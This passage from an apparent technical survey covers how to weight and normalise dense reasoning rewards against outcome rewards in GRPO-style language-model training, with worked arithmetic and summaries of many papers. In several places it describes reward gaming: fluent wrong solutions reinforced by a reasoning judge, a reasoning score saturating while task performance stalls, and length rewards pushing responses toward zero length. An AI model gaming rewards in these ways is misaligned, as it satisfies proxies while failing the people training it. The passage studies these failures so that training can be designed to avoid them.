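where s is the reasoning score. The weight cancels, so ω = 0.01 gives these groups the same full-strength reasoning signal as ω = 10. Such groups are common on hard prompts. Programs usually add a small constant to the spread, such as the 0.0001 in the code on NVlabs' *DLER GDPO* page, but this matters only when the weighted scores barely differ. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) describes the same mechanism with a length penalty, which can take over in groups with uniform outcomes and drive responses towards zero length. Normalising first avoids the cancellation, because the reasoning term in these groups is still multiplied by ω.

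### GDPO

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason not to add rewards before normalising them. Suppose a group has two responses, and each can earn two rewards of 0 or 1. GRPO's advantages are −0.71 and 0.71 whether the totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, so a response that earns both rewards gets no more credit than one that earns a single reward.

The method first normalises each reward separately within the group, then takes the weighted sum of the results. Finally, it subtracts the mean of these sums over the whole batch and divides by their standard deviation. Before this last step, reward totals of 0 and 2 give advantages of −1.41 and 1.41, twice as large as those for totals of 0 and 1.

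The batch step scales both terms alike, so it doesn't change their ratio. It keeps the advantages at a stable size when a designer adds more rewards, and without it some runs failed to converge. It also makes a larger ω shrink the outcome term instead of enlarging the whole advantage. The overall scale still varies with the data. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) shows that with a single reward, the batch step multiplies GRPO's advantages by √(B/M) when only M of the B groups have any spread in reward, so the advantages double if a quarter of the groups do.

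One of the examples in *GDPO* doesn't work. Three responses earn 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, so every total is 1 and GRPO gives no signal. At equal weights GDPO gives none either, contrary to what the paper states, because the two normalised rewards are exact opposites and cancel. The methods do differ when four responses earn 1, 0, 0 and 0 on one reward and 0, 1, 1 and 0 on the other. GRPO scores the first three equally, while GDPO gives them 0.73, 0.42 and 0.42, favouring the one with the rarer success.

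In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to continuous scores from a judge. In image captioning, an accurate but clumsy caption and a fluent but less accurate one can have the same total score, so adding the scores before normalising makes the captions indistinguishable. They found that normalising each score separately improved on GRPO.

If the designer's goal is the weighted sum itself, nothing is lost by giving two responses with the same total the same credit, because they are equally good. Normalising each reward separately changes that goal by making the weights differ from prompt to prompt. The outcome rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5 when the model solves a prompt half the time and 0.22 when it solves it 5% of the time, so a right answer counts about 2.3 times as much on the harder prompt.

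### What GDPO gained in practice

In the table, the first figure in each pair is accuracy in percent. The second is the percentage of responses that used the correct format, for tool calls, or stayed within the 4,000-token limit, for AIME problems. The tool-calling figures are averages over five runs.

| Test and model | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 17.9 / 4.7 | 30.2 / 76.3 | 32.8 / 80.7 |
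| Tool calls, Qwen2.5-3B | 31.9 / 58.4 | 39.2 / 81.6 | 40.9 / 82.2 |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8 / 8.5 | 23.1 / 89.2 | 29.4 / 93.5 |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4 / 14.4 | 50.2 / 97.9 | 53.1 / 99.8 |
| AIME, Qwen3-4B | 63.7 / 28.7 | 54.6 / 97.5 | 56.9 / 99.9 |

On AIME, neither method beat the untrained model's accuracy, but GDPO lost less accuracy than GRPO while shortening the responses. Across all five mathematics tests and three models, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in 10 of 15 comparisons, less accurate in four and level in one. Its responses exceeded the length limit less often in all 15.

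Some of that difference may come from a larger effective weight on length. When 15 of 16 responses are within the limit, the length reward has a standard deviation of 0.24, while correctness has a standard deviation of 0.5 if half the answers are right. Normalising the two separately then roughly doubles the influence of length relative to correctness. Liu, Dong and colleagues tested length weights below 1 but not above it, so they didn't check whether GRPO with a larger length weight would give the same results. But a larger length weight wouldn't obviously explain the better accuracy.

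Summing the rewards first but not dividing by the standard deviation did not help. On tool calls, the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 29.3% for accuracy and 0% for format. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1. In groups where all responses have the same correctness reward, dividing by the standard deviation, as ordinary GRPO does, enlarges the format signal. Without that, the signal may have been too weak for the model to learn the format.

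Even with separate normalisation, the length weight had little effect. Reducing it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME responses by at most 1.3 percentage points for the 7-billion-parameter model. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. Liu, Dong and colleagues argue that length is much easier to control than correctness, so the model satisfies the length reward first at almost any weight.

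Equal scaling can also be the wrong default. With five uncorrelated rewards, Ichihara and colleagues' result implies that each reward, including correctness, has a correlation of 1/√5, or 0.45, with the advantage. Verma tried four versions of GDPO on a search agent, the first with five reward terms, and none beat the existing method. Verma attributes this to the diluted correctness signal, though one run also ran out of memory. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues that GDPO is still a form of reward weighting, so conflicting rewards can push the policy in opposite directions.

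### Two samples keep only the sign

In their game experiments, He and colleagues normalise the judge's scores over two versions of each turn. If the scores are a and b, with a higher, each is (a − b)/2 from the mean. The standard deviation is also (a − b)/2, so the normalised scores are always 1 and −1. With the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the group size, they are always 0.71 and −0.71.

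*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with two samples GRPO keeps only the sign of the difference between their scores. Scores of 0.71 and 0.69 therefore have the same effect as scores of 0.9 and 0.1. At ω = 0.2, the better sample gains 0.2 and the worse one loses 0.2 in both cases.

Normalisation makes noise in the judge's scores more harmful. Suppose each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the kind of error that *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) uses to analyse when a judge reverses the sign of an advantage. If the true scores differ by 0.02, the judge ranks the two versions in the wrong order 39% of the time. If they differ by 0.2, it does so about 0.2% of the time. After normalisation, training treats both rankings as equally strong evidence, even though the first is much less reliable.

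With larger groups, normalisation preserves some information about relative gaps but still stretches a narrow set of scores to the same scale as a wide one. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the minimum noise in GRPO's update for a prompt, measured as squared error, is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. Halving the spread of the scores without reducing their noise therefore quadruples that minimum. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), removing the division by the standard deviation improved quality and diversity when the reward came from a noisy learned scorer, but made little difference with sparse, noise-free rewards.

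One compromise is to divide by a spread measured over the whole batch. If that spread is 0.2, two scores that differ by 0.02 give advantages of ±0.05, and two that differ by 0.8 give ±2. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) tested this in a recommender whose reward was the share of people who had named an item. With group scaling, an item named by one person in 40 could earn the same advantage as an item that all 40 named. One run with group scaling diverged after about 850 steps, while a run with batch-level scaling kept improving. But group scaling worked better on a 2-billion-parameter model with a length control, so amplifying small differences isn't always harmful.

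He et al. didn't test subtracting the mean from the scores without also rescaling them. That would have kept the baseline without enlarging small gaps between scores.

### A fixed weight on a shrinking return

The same method subtracts the batch average from the return term but leaves its scale unchanged. At ω = 0.2, the reasoning term has a size of 0.2 regardless of the returns. It is therefore a fifth of the size of the return term when the returns have a spread of 1, and the same size when their spread falls to 0.2.

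The spread can fall that far as players improve, particularly in tic-tac-toe, where good play leads to draws. The table shows three invented batches of 100 games of equal length, scored 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The last column compares average absolute sizes.

| Wins, draws, losses | Spread of returns | Spread of reasoning term divided by spread of returns | Reasoning term's share of the advantage |
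|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 0, 50 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 17% |
| 10, 80, 10 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 50% |
| 2, 96, 2 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 83% |

The share rises faster than the ratio of spreads because a draw has a return advantage of zero in these batches. In the last batch, the reasoning score alone determines what training reinforces in 96 of the 100 games. A designer who set ω = 0.2 to keep the reasoning score secondary would lose that balance late in training. The same drift could have contributed to the late fall in MiniHanabi at ω = 0.3, but He and colleagues don't report the spread of the returns.

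The same weight also has different effects in different games, because their payoffs have different ranges. Dividing returns by their batch spread would remove these differences, but in the last batch above, doing so would also multiply the advantages of the four decisive games by five.

Liu, Shen and colleagues use the opposite arrangement in their persuasion experiments. They divide the outcome term by its group's standard deviation but only centre the belief reward, intending the weight λ alone to control the belief reward's contribution. If the outcome rewards have a spread of 3 and the weighted belief rewards a spread of 0.15, the belief term starts at 5% of the outcome term's size. Dividing the outcome term by 3 raises this to 15%.

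The measurements show an increase of about that size. At λ = 0.5, the raw spread of the belief reward was 4.9% of the outcome reward's, but the belief term made up 15.6% of the advantage. At λ = 1, the corresponding figures were 8.6% and 27.1%, so more than a quarter of the training signal came from a reward that barely separates full acceptance from conditional acceptance.

### Reporting the dense share

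Weights from different papers can't be compared directly, even when the formulas look alike. The next table shows how the size of the dense term relative to the outcome term changes when a designer multiplies all the raw scores of one kind by 10. It assumes that both kinds of score vary within each group.

| Method | Outcome rewards × 10 | Dense rewards × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Add first, then normalise | a tenth | ten times |
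| GDPO | unchanged | unchanged |
| He and colleagues | a tenth | unchanged |
| Liu, Shen and colleagues | unchanged | ten times |

A more useful number to report alongside the weight is the dense term's share of the advantage:

dense share = average |dense term| / (average |outcome term| + average |dense term|)

Here the dense term already includes the weight, and the averages cover every output in a batch. When a method adds the rewards first, the same calculation works once the advantage is split into each reward's contribution. By this measure, the weight of 0.2 used by He and colleagues gives a share of 17% when wins and losses are equally common in tic-tac-toe, close to the 15.6% in the persuasion experiments, where the weight was 0.5.

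Average absolute sizes are better here than standard deviations, which a few extreme returns can dominate. With He and colleagues' penalty of 10, one illegal move in 100 games would by itself give the returns a standard deviation of about 1. The reasoning term would then look small even if it determined most of the other updates.

Researchers should report the share throughout training, since a single figure from the start would not show the drift in tic-tac-toe. It would also help to report it separately for groups with uniform outcomes, where the dense term is the only signal.

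The share doesn't measure everything that matters. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that the size of an advantage determines how heavily a response is weighted in the update, but the size of the gradient also depends on the response's tokens and the current policy. A high share also doesn't mean that the dense reward is helping. In the persuasion experiments, the share correlated strongly with the acceptance rate in training (r = 0.786), yet the model with λ = 1 had the larger share and did worse on the test scenarios.

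## How to choose the weight

A short calculation gives the best dense weight, ω, for a single update as a function of noise, bias and batch size. It doesn't give the best weight for a whole run, so a designer still needs trial runs or a rule that changes ω during training.

### The best weight for one update

Let h be the gradient of the true objective and u a noisy update. If the objective is smooth, a step of size η along u raises it by about

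η(u · h) − η²L‖u‖²/2

where L measures how sharply the objective curves. Averaging over batches and choosing the best η gives an expected gain of

(average of u · h)² / (2L × average of ‖u‖²)

Apart from the constant 2L, this is the efficiency that Singh and colleagues measure. The best ω for one step maximises it.

Choose units in which the true gradient has length 1. The return term averages to the true gradient and has noise V_R, the average squared length of its random part. The dense term has noise V_C, and its average has a component a along the true gradient and a component b at right angles to it. If the two noises are uncorrelated, the combined update has

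expected progress = 1 + aω

mean squared update = (1 + aω)² + b²ω² + V_R + V_Cω²

Maximising (expected progress)² / (mean squared update) is the same as minimising (V_R + (b² + V_C)ω²) / (1 + aω)². Setting the derivative to zero gives

ω* = a × V_R / (b² + V_C)

The best weight, ω*, increases with the noise in the returns and with the dense signal's agreement with the true gradient, a. It decreases with the noise in the dense signal and with how much that signal moves the policy in other directions. If a is negative, ω* is also negative.

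For example, if a = 0.5, b² = 0.5, V_R = 9 and V_C = 1, then ω* = 0.5 × 9 / 1.5 = 3. A batch 16 times larger divides V_R and V_C by 16 but doesn't change a or b, so ω* = 0.5 × 0.5625 / 0.5625 = 0.5. The table gives the efficiency at several weights.

| ω | Original batch | Batch 16 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.640 |
| 0.5 | 0.143 | 0.690 |
| 1 | 0.176 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 0.217 | 0.526 |
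| 10 | 0.185 | 0.388 |

The dense reward more than doubles the expected gain from a step with the original batch, but adds at most 8% with the larger batch, where a weight of 3 is worse than no dense reward. A weight tuned in small experiments may therefore be too large for the full run. This problem doesn't arise for a dense signal with b = 0, because the batch size cancels out.

With the original batch, halving or doubling the best weight loses less than a tenth of the gain, so a rough estimate of the best weight is good enough.

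The two noises are probably correlated in practice, because both terms come from the same sampled text. If their covariance is c, the best weight becomes (aV_R − c) / (b² + V_C − ac). In the example, c = 1 raises the best weight from 3 to 3.5 but lowers the efficiency at that weight from 0.217 to 0.180.

### What one step leaves out

The formula depends on a, b and both noise terms, which a designer can only estimate. Gradient tests of this kind have overestimated the accuracy achieved with dense rewards. They also describe a single policy, but the policy changes during training.

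Over a long run, a fixed weight moves the point where training comes to rest. Near the best policy, the win rate J falls with the square of the distance from it, and a small weight moves the resting point by a distance proportional to ω. The loss is about

½ω² × ∇Cᵀ H⁻¹ ∇C

where ∇C is the gradient of the reasoning score at the best policy and H is the curvature of J there. Doubling the weight therefore quadruples the loss, as in the earlier example where the loss was ω²/4.

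The benefit of a dense term also shrinks as training goes on. The term helps because it adds progress faster than it adds noise, but it doesn't remove any of the noise already in the returns. Near the best policy, hardly any progress is left to add. A short run can therefore justify a larger weight than a long one, and there is a case for lowering the weight during a run.

A large weight can be unsafe even early in training and even when the dense reward's gradient agrees well with the true gradient. Singh and colleagues' dense reward was well aligned, so the formula would have favoured a large weight, but accuracy fell sharply at a weight of 5. Those runs used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, and some of the drop could have come from update steps that were too large at that weight.

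### Running a sweep

The more dependable method is to train at several weights and measure the true objective on held-out tasks. Designers can't use the combined training reward to choose the weight, and in the persuasion experiments even choosing by the training acceptance rate would have given the wrong one. They need two held-out sets, one for choosing the weight and one for reporting the result.

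Performance changes little near the best weight, so the weights tested can be far apart, for example 0, 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 3. If the best of these is at the end of the range, the range is too narrow. The run at ω = 0 should use the same prompt and output format as the others, since asking a model for structured reasoning can improve its performance even without a reasoning reward.

Comparing weights requires each run's final score as well as its best. In MiniHanabi, weights of 0.2 and 0.3 had similar peak scores but very different final scores. A designer who plans to stop early can choose the weight by peak score, but only if the stopping rule uses different data from the final test. Singh and colleagues avoided this problem by using the first evaluation after each run had used its budget, rather than selecting a checkpoint. Run length also matters. Their prompt-selection method led plain GRPO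 by 1.9 points at the planned budget but by only 0.5 at twice that budget, and a dense reward's early lead could shrink in the same way.

Most published sweeps use one seed per weight, which is far too few to detect small differences. Singh and colleagues used 60 seeds to measure a gain of 0.8 points from prompt selection, with a 95% interval of 0.4 to 1.1. With the same variation between seeds, five seeds would give an interval of about ±1.7 points and three seeds about ±3.4. Pairing, in which the compared methods share training prompts and evaluation samples for each seed, already narrows these intervals.

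Choosing the weight with the best score also biases the estimate of its gain upward. If five weights are equally good and each score has a standard error of one point, the best score will be about 1.2 points above the average by luck. The designer should therefore rerun the chosen weight and ω = 0 on new seeds before trusting the gain.

The learning rate needs tuning at each weight, including zero. In the worked example, the best learning rate is 0.1/L at ω = 0 and 0.031/L at ω = 10. At 0.1/L, the run at ω = 10 gets worse on average with each step, but at 0.031/L it gains nearly twice as much per step as the run without a dense reward does at 0.1/L. The Adam optimiser corrects for the overall size of the updates, but the best learning rate still depends on how noisy they are.

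An untuned baseline makes the dense reward look better than it is. No single correction works for every model, since doubling plain GRPO's constant learning rate raised accuracy by 1.9 points on Qwen3-0.6B but lowered it by about three points on Qwen2.5-1.5B.

Testing five weights at three learning rates with five seeds each already takes 75 runs. It takes less compute to screen every combination with one or two seeds, discard the settings that clearly fail, and use most of the runs on ω = 0 and the one or two best candidates.

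If the model trains on several tasks at once, there may be no single good weight. *CONCUR* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) trained three models on a mixture of mathematics, code, instruction following and writing. Every task had a secondary reward for short responses, and writing also had one from a learned reward model. The paper tried weights of 1, 0.5 and 0 on these secondary rewards. Lowering the weight from 1 to 0 raised the mathematics score by more than seven points on every model and lowered the writing score by more than four. Lowering it only to 0.5 improved mathematics far less. When every answer in a group was correct, the length reward alone ranked them at any weight above zero.

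### Lowering or raising the weight on a schedule

The dense reward's bias matters most late in training, so the obvious response is to start with the dense reward and shift to the sparse one. The dense reward helps while successes are rare, and by the end the policy is trained on the outcome alone.

Sahoo (2025), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid*, tested a simple version on Qwen3-4B with grade-school mathematics problems. The reward was

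w × sparse reward + (1 − w) × dense reward

with w at 0 for the first 50 steps, rising in a straight line to 1 at step 150, and staying there until step 200. In terms of ω, the dense weight falls to 1 at step 100 and to a third at step 125. The dense reward combined closeness to the right number, the model's confidence in its own text, surface signs of reasoning such as step words and mathematical symbols, and agreement between the reasoning and the answer.

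| Reward | Accuracy | Stability score |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse only | 40% | 0.862 |
| Dense only | 28% | 0.911 |
| Dense to sparse | 33% | 0.755 |
| Sparse to dense | 33% | 0.904 |

The results don't support the abstract's claim that the hybrid rewards converge faster and are more stable than either pure reward. The dense-to-sparse schedule was the least stable of the four runs by the paper's measure, and neither schedule matched the sparse reward's accuracy. All four runs reached their best accuracy at step 4 or 5. If the paper counts steps the same way throughout, that is long before the schedules begin to change anything.

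The test used only one seed and 100 problems, so the gap between 40% and 33% is about one standard error. It gives no reason to use a schedule, but it is only weak evidence against a schedule with a better dense reward.

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) ran a larger test in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, training agents on 61 Atari games with a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. Lowering the bonus steadily during training worked better across the games than keeping it fixed. But the decaying version also normalised the game's own reward, which helped a little by itself. On the games where the bonus was most useful, decay scored slightly lower than a constant bonus with the same normalisation (384 against 427), but the intervals were so wide that the order could easily be the reverse.

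The main weakness of any fixed schedule is that its timing doesn't depend on the model's progress. Training stalls if the dense reward fades before the model starts to succeed, and the bias from the dense reward lasts longer than necessary if successes become common early.

Some schedules run in the opposite direction. Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026), in *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, train a model to turn an image into a short list of facts and then answer from the list alone. Their penalty on the length of the list is

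λ(t) = λ_max × min(1, t / T_warmup)

so it rises from zero during a warm-up period. The model first learns to write a usable list and only then comes under pressure to shorten it. The same schedule moves all the weight from answers based on the image to answers based on the list.

Raising the weight is fairly safe here because a short list is rewarded only if it leads to the right answer. The reward for correct formatting belongs to the image-based part, so it also disappears once the warm-up ends. The paper reports that GDPO gives 2% higher accuracy on average than GRPO, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the schedule.

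A reasoning bonus that a model can earn with a wrong answer lacks this protection, and raising its weight during training would introduce the most bias at the end. A constant ω can unintentionally have the same effect when the spread of the returns shrinks, as in the tic-tac-toe batches.

### Weights set from each batch

*SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) recomputes the weights at every step from the rewards in the current batch. Each reward's weight is proportional to its *coefficient of variation*, which is its standard deviation divided by its mean. The reasoning is that the model can learn little more from a reward that hardly varies any more, so the remaining differences in that reward are mostly noise. The calculation takes almost no compute.

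The test task was tool calling, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct formatting. The figures are overall accuracy on a function-calling benchmark, averaged over four evaluation runs.

| Model and method | Equal weights | Weights from the batch |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 32.6% | 33.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GDPO | 33.8% | 34.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO | 36.3% | 36.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GDPO | 35.6% | 36.6% |

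All four changes are positive, but the largest is about one point, and repeated evaluations don't show how much the results would vary between training runs. In a later comparison by Leng and colleagues, the method's average score over 15 benchmarks was 0.1 and 0.4 points below ordinary GDPO on two models and 0.6 points above it on the third.

The rule has a more basic problem when applied to a reasoning reward. An outcome reward of 0 or 1 with success rate p has a coefficient of variation of √((1 − p)/p). If the reasoning scores keep a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the weight on reasoning relative to the outcome is 0.08 when the model is right 5% of the time, 0.33 at 50%, 1 at 90% and 2.3 at 98%. The dense reward therefore gets the least weight when successes are rare and the most when the model is nearly always right, which is the reverse of a dense-to-sparse schedule's aim.

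Similarly, in the tool-calling runs, the correctness reward levelled off after 25 to 30 steps and its spread collapsed, so the weight moved to formatting. That did no visible harm, since a correctly formatted call is useful. But the batch statistics don't show which reward is the goal. He, Bi and colleagues allow the designer to multiply each weight by a fixed priority, which can correct the balance, but the designer must then choose a number again.

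### Weights learned from the true reward

A learning algorithm can also adjust the weight according to its effect on the true objective. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, set this up as two nested problems. The inner one trains the policy on

true reward + z(s, a) × extra reward

where z is a learned weight that can differ between situations s and actions a. The outer one changes z to raise the true reward alone.

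The link between the two is the policy update. If the policy takes a step of size η, then for a single weight ω the chain rule gives

change in J per unit of ω ≈ η × (∇J after the step) · (dense part of the update)

The weight goes up when the dense update points the same way as the true gradient, meaning *a* in the one-step formula is positive. It goes down when they point in opposing directions, and can become negative. The algorithm evaluates the true gradient after the step, so a weight that makes the policy overshoot should also come down.

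In a pole-balancing task, Hu and colleagues gave a small extra reward for pushing in the right direction, and the learned weights rose from 1 to as much as 1.8. When they reversed the reward to penalise those pushes, adding it at full strength kept performance low throughout training. The learned weights turned negative, and two of the method's three versions recovered to balancing for about 180 of 200 steps, close to what the agent achieved with no extra reward. These results are averages over 20 seeds.

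In a pole-balancing task, a single learned weight worked faster and better than one that varied by situation when the extra reward was helpful everywhere or harmful everywhere. The single weight did worse when the extra reward was helpful with the pole leaning one way and harmful with it leaning the other. A judge of written reasoning is probably also reliable on some prompts and misleading on others, which is an argument for varying the weight by prompt, as the HERO method does.

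Learned weights are harder to use with language models. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* notes the overhead of the additional level of optimisation. To learn a single weight, the trainer has to keep a separate dense gradient as large as the model and compare it with a later estimate of the true gradient. That estimate comes from the same sparse returns, so when every answer in a batch fails, the estimate is zero and the weight doesn't change.

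*A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids second derivatives, lists reward shaping as an application and is partly aimed at fine-tuning language models. It requires that all policies that are best under the combined reward do equally well on the true reward. This requirement fails if, for example, two policies tie for the highest combined reward at ω = 0.25 but win 60% and 50% of their games. The win rate at that weight then depends on which policy training finds.

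*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses validation results in a simpler way. Its method rewards accuracy, brevity and clarity, with fixed relative weights chosen by the designer. It multiplies the whole reward by 0.5 when a new checkpoint doesn't improve on the earlier trade-offs between the three, and by a larger factor, up to 2, when it does.

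On a mathematics benchmark with Qwen3-8B, average accuracy rose by at most 1.8 points in seven of nine comparisons with fixed weights and fell by at most 1.0 point in the other two. Three of the nine comparisons used GRPO, which divides by the group's standard deviation, so a factor shared by the whole group cancels. Unless the implementation omits that division, the GRPO differences, including the 1.8-point gain, are noise between runs.

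A second method from the same paper does change the relative weights, shifting them towards the objectives whose gradients contribute most to overall improvement. It produced better trade-offs than fixed weights in the main experiments. But brevity and clarity are among its goals, so a better trade-off doesn't necessarily mean higher accuracy.

### Limiting the loss with a constraint

Instead of choosing ω, a designer can state how much performance the dense reward may cost and let an algorithm find the weight. Chen, Hong and colleagues do this for their Atari bonus. They require the policy trained with the bonus to earn as much game reward as the best policy trained without it. The training reward becomes

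(1 + α) × game reward + bonus

so the bonus has a relative weight of 1/(1 + α). The multiplier α changes by the rule

α ← α − β × (game reward with the bonus − game reward without it)

where β is a step size. If the policy with the bonus falls behind, α rises and the bonus counts for less. At α = 3, for example, its relative weight is a quarter.

Nobody knows the best possible score in advance, so the algorithm trains a second policy on the game reward alone and uses it as the reference. The two policies take turns collecting data, and each learns from the other's games, which works only while the policies remain similar.

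Chen, Hong and colleagues report the probability that one method outscores another on a game. A fixed bonus beat training without a bonus with probability 0.49, so it didn't help on average. The constrained version beat training without a bonus with probability 0.65 (95% interval 0.62 to 0.67) and beat the decaying bonus with probability 0.59. They also tuned the fixed weight on a subset of games, and no single value worked well in all of them. The multiplier α usually rose during training, as in a dense-to-sparse schedule, but in some games it fell. In one of these, *Carnival*, the score jumped late in training as the bonus gained weight, which a fixed decay would have prevented.

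The gains were less consistent with a different bonus and the same settings, so the starting value of α and the step size β may need tuning instead of ω. An exploration bonus also fades as situations become familiar, but a judge can reward the same polished reasoning indefinitely. For a language model, a second policy would require substantially more memory and computation.

A cheaper alternative is a fixed floor on accuracy. *Constraint-Rectified Training for Efficient Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives a rule of this kind for shortening a model's reasoning:

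λ ← max(0, λ + η × (reference accuracy − ε − current accuracy))

The weight λ multiplies the accuracy term, η is the step size for updating λ, and ε is the drop in accuracy the designer will accept. If the reference model scores 80% and ε is two points, the current model needs to score at least 78%. If it scores 75%, λ rises in proportion to the three-point shortfall. With 64 problems in a batch, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of five points, so η has to be small enough that λ responds to average accuracy over many batches.

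The same rule could limit a reasoning reward, with 1/λ as the dense weight. But it protects the true reward less than the Atari method does, which always gives that reward a weight of at least 1. With this rule, λ can fall to zero when accuracy is well above the floor. Training then optimizes only the secondary reward until accuracy drops, so accuracy can settle at the floor.

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) reports this in a small grid world, where the agent learned to use up the rate of violations it was allowed. The paper also tests constraints on Qwen2.5 models with grade-school mathematics problems. The main reward was for short answers, with constraints on correctness, format and giving a whole number. The table shows the share of correct answers.

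| Model size | GDPO, no constraint | Constraint, rewards added first | Constraint, normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 62.9% | 64.0% | 71.2% |
| 3 billion | 77.0% | 75.1% | 80.2% |
| 7 billion | 76.8% | 73.1% | 88.7% |

With GDPO, the largest model cut its answers to 127 tokens on average and was no more accurate than the 3-billion-parameter model. With the constraint and separate normalisation, it used 257 tokens and its accuracy was 11.9 points higher. Girgis and colleagues didn't include a run trained on correctness alone, so they measured the gain only against GDPO, which is one way of balancing the rewards. GDPO with a larger fixed weight on correctness might have closed some of the gap.

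The middle column shows how normalisation can defeat a constraint. If the algorithm adds the rewards before normalising them, dividing by their shared standard deviation changes the balance set by the multipliers. In a driving task, the multiplier for staying on the road rose almost to its maximum, but the car still missed the target.

The floor should be the accuracy of a run at ω = 0 with the same budget. The starting model's accuracy is too low, because a model could exceed it while missing most of the gain from outcome-only training. Setting the floor too high does less harm, because λ then keeps rising and the dense weight shrinks towards zero.

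## Making the reasoning reward depend on the outcome

A small weight on the reasoning reward limits how much a wrong answer can gain from reasoning that looks good. A designer can also withhold the reasoning reward from wrong answers, as Zhang and colleagues did with their evidence score and Verma did to repair a search agent. The argument for this is that the form of the reward matters more than its weight.

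### Four solutions, three ways of combining

Suppose a model writes four solutions to one problem, two right and two wrong. A judge scores the reasoning in the right ones at 0.90 and 0.40 and in the wrong ones at 0.95 and 0.20, so a wrong solution gets the highest score. The table shows the GRPO advantages when the dense reward has a weight of 1.

| Solution | Add raw rewards | Normalise each reward first | Score reasoning among right solutions only |
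|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 0.90 | 1.26 | 1.90 | 2.00 |
| Right, 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Wrong, 0.95 | −0.26 | 0.05 | −1.00 |
| Wrong, 0.20 | −1.46 | −2.29 | −1.00 |

Adding the raw rewards mildly discourages the fluent wrong solution. Normalising each reward before adding them, as GDPO does, enlarges the reasoning scores relative to the outcomes, so training slightly reinforces that solution. If only correct solutions can earn a reasoning advantage, the fluent wrong solution's advantage stays at −1 whatever the weight on the reasoning reward.

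A smaller weight would also work here, because the fluent wrong solution gets a positive advantage only when the weight is above 1.48 with raw rewards or above 0.95 with separate normalisation. But the threshold varies between groups, and in a group of eight with one right answer it can be as low as 1/7 with either method, assuming scores between 0 and 1. A weight below 1/7 therefore prevents wrong answers from getting a positive advantage in any mixed group of eight, but it leaves the reasoning score little influence among the right answers.

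The weight ω still matters when only the right solutions receive a reasoning score. The right solution with a score of 0.40 has an advantage of 1 − ω, so when ω is above 2, training discourages it more than it discourages the wrong ones.

### Gates in programming and tool use

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior-GRPO*, use a simple gate for programming problems. The reward is

format + passed + passed × reasoning score

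where "passed" is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. The reasoning score, between 0 and 1, comes from a reward model that learned to prefer improved explanations to deliberately damaged ones. In the four-solution example, this reward gives advantages of 1.27 and 0.68 to the right solutions and −0.98 to both wrong ones.

Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct averaged 50.4% on a set of programming benchmarks before training, 54.9% after training without the reasoning score and 57.4% after training with it. The gated reward raised another 7-billion-parameter model's average on three mathematics tests from 48.0% to 51.5%. More than half of that gain comes from solving two more problems on a 30-question AIME test.

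In a later version, which renames the method ReCode, Fan and colleagues compared the gate with two looser rewards over 500 training steps. Adding the reasoning score regardless of test results worked worst. The score rose to nearly 1.0 within 50 steps while performance stagnated. Multiplying the score by the share of tests passed worked better, but not as well as the strict gate. Both looser rewards used a weight of 1, so the comparison doesn't show how a small ungated weight would have performed.

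*ParaAgent* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a gate on a 4-billion-parameter agent that finds and calls software tools. One of the agent's rewards depends on the quality of its plan, such as whether it lists the dependencies between tools correctly and whether the calls follow the planned order. The gate multiplies this reward by the final answer's score, limited to between 0 and 1. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

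| Reward in training | ToolBench | API-Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 49.7 | 24 |
| Plan reward without the gate | 40.6 | 20 |
| No plan reward | 44.6 | 18 |
| No format reward | 44.2 | 14 |

On ToolBench, removing the gate caused the largest drop, nine points, and the agent scored four points lower with an ungated plan reward than with none. Yue and colleagues explain that a plan can be consistent with itself and still leave out tools the task needs. The nine-point drop is fairly convincing, but the four-point gap could be chance, because one of the three task sets behind the average has only 61 tasks. On API-Bank, which has 50 tasks in all, removing the format reward caused the largest drop, and the agent completed one more task with the ungated plan reward than with no plan reward.

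### PAPO: comparing right answers with each other

*PAPO* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the method in the last column of the four-solution table. It normalises the outcome reward over the whole group and the reasoning scores over only the correct answers, then adds the two advantages with a weight of 1. If a group has fewer than two correct answers, the reasoning term is zero.

The scores come from GPT-OSS-20B, a language model that compares each right answer with a reference solution. It gives 0 for fatally flawed reasoning, 0.5 for reasoning with minor gaps and 1 for fully correct reasoning.

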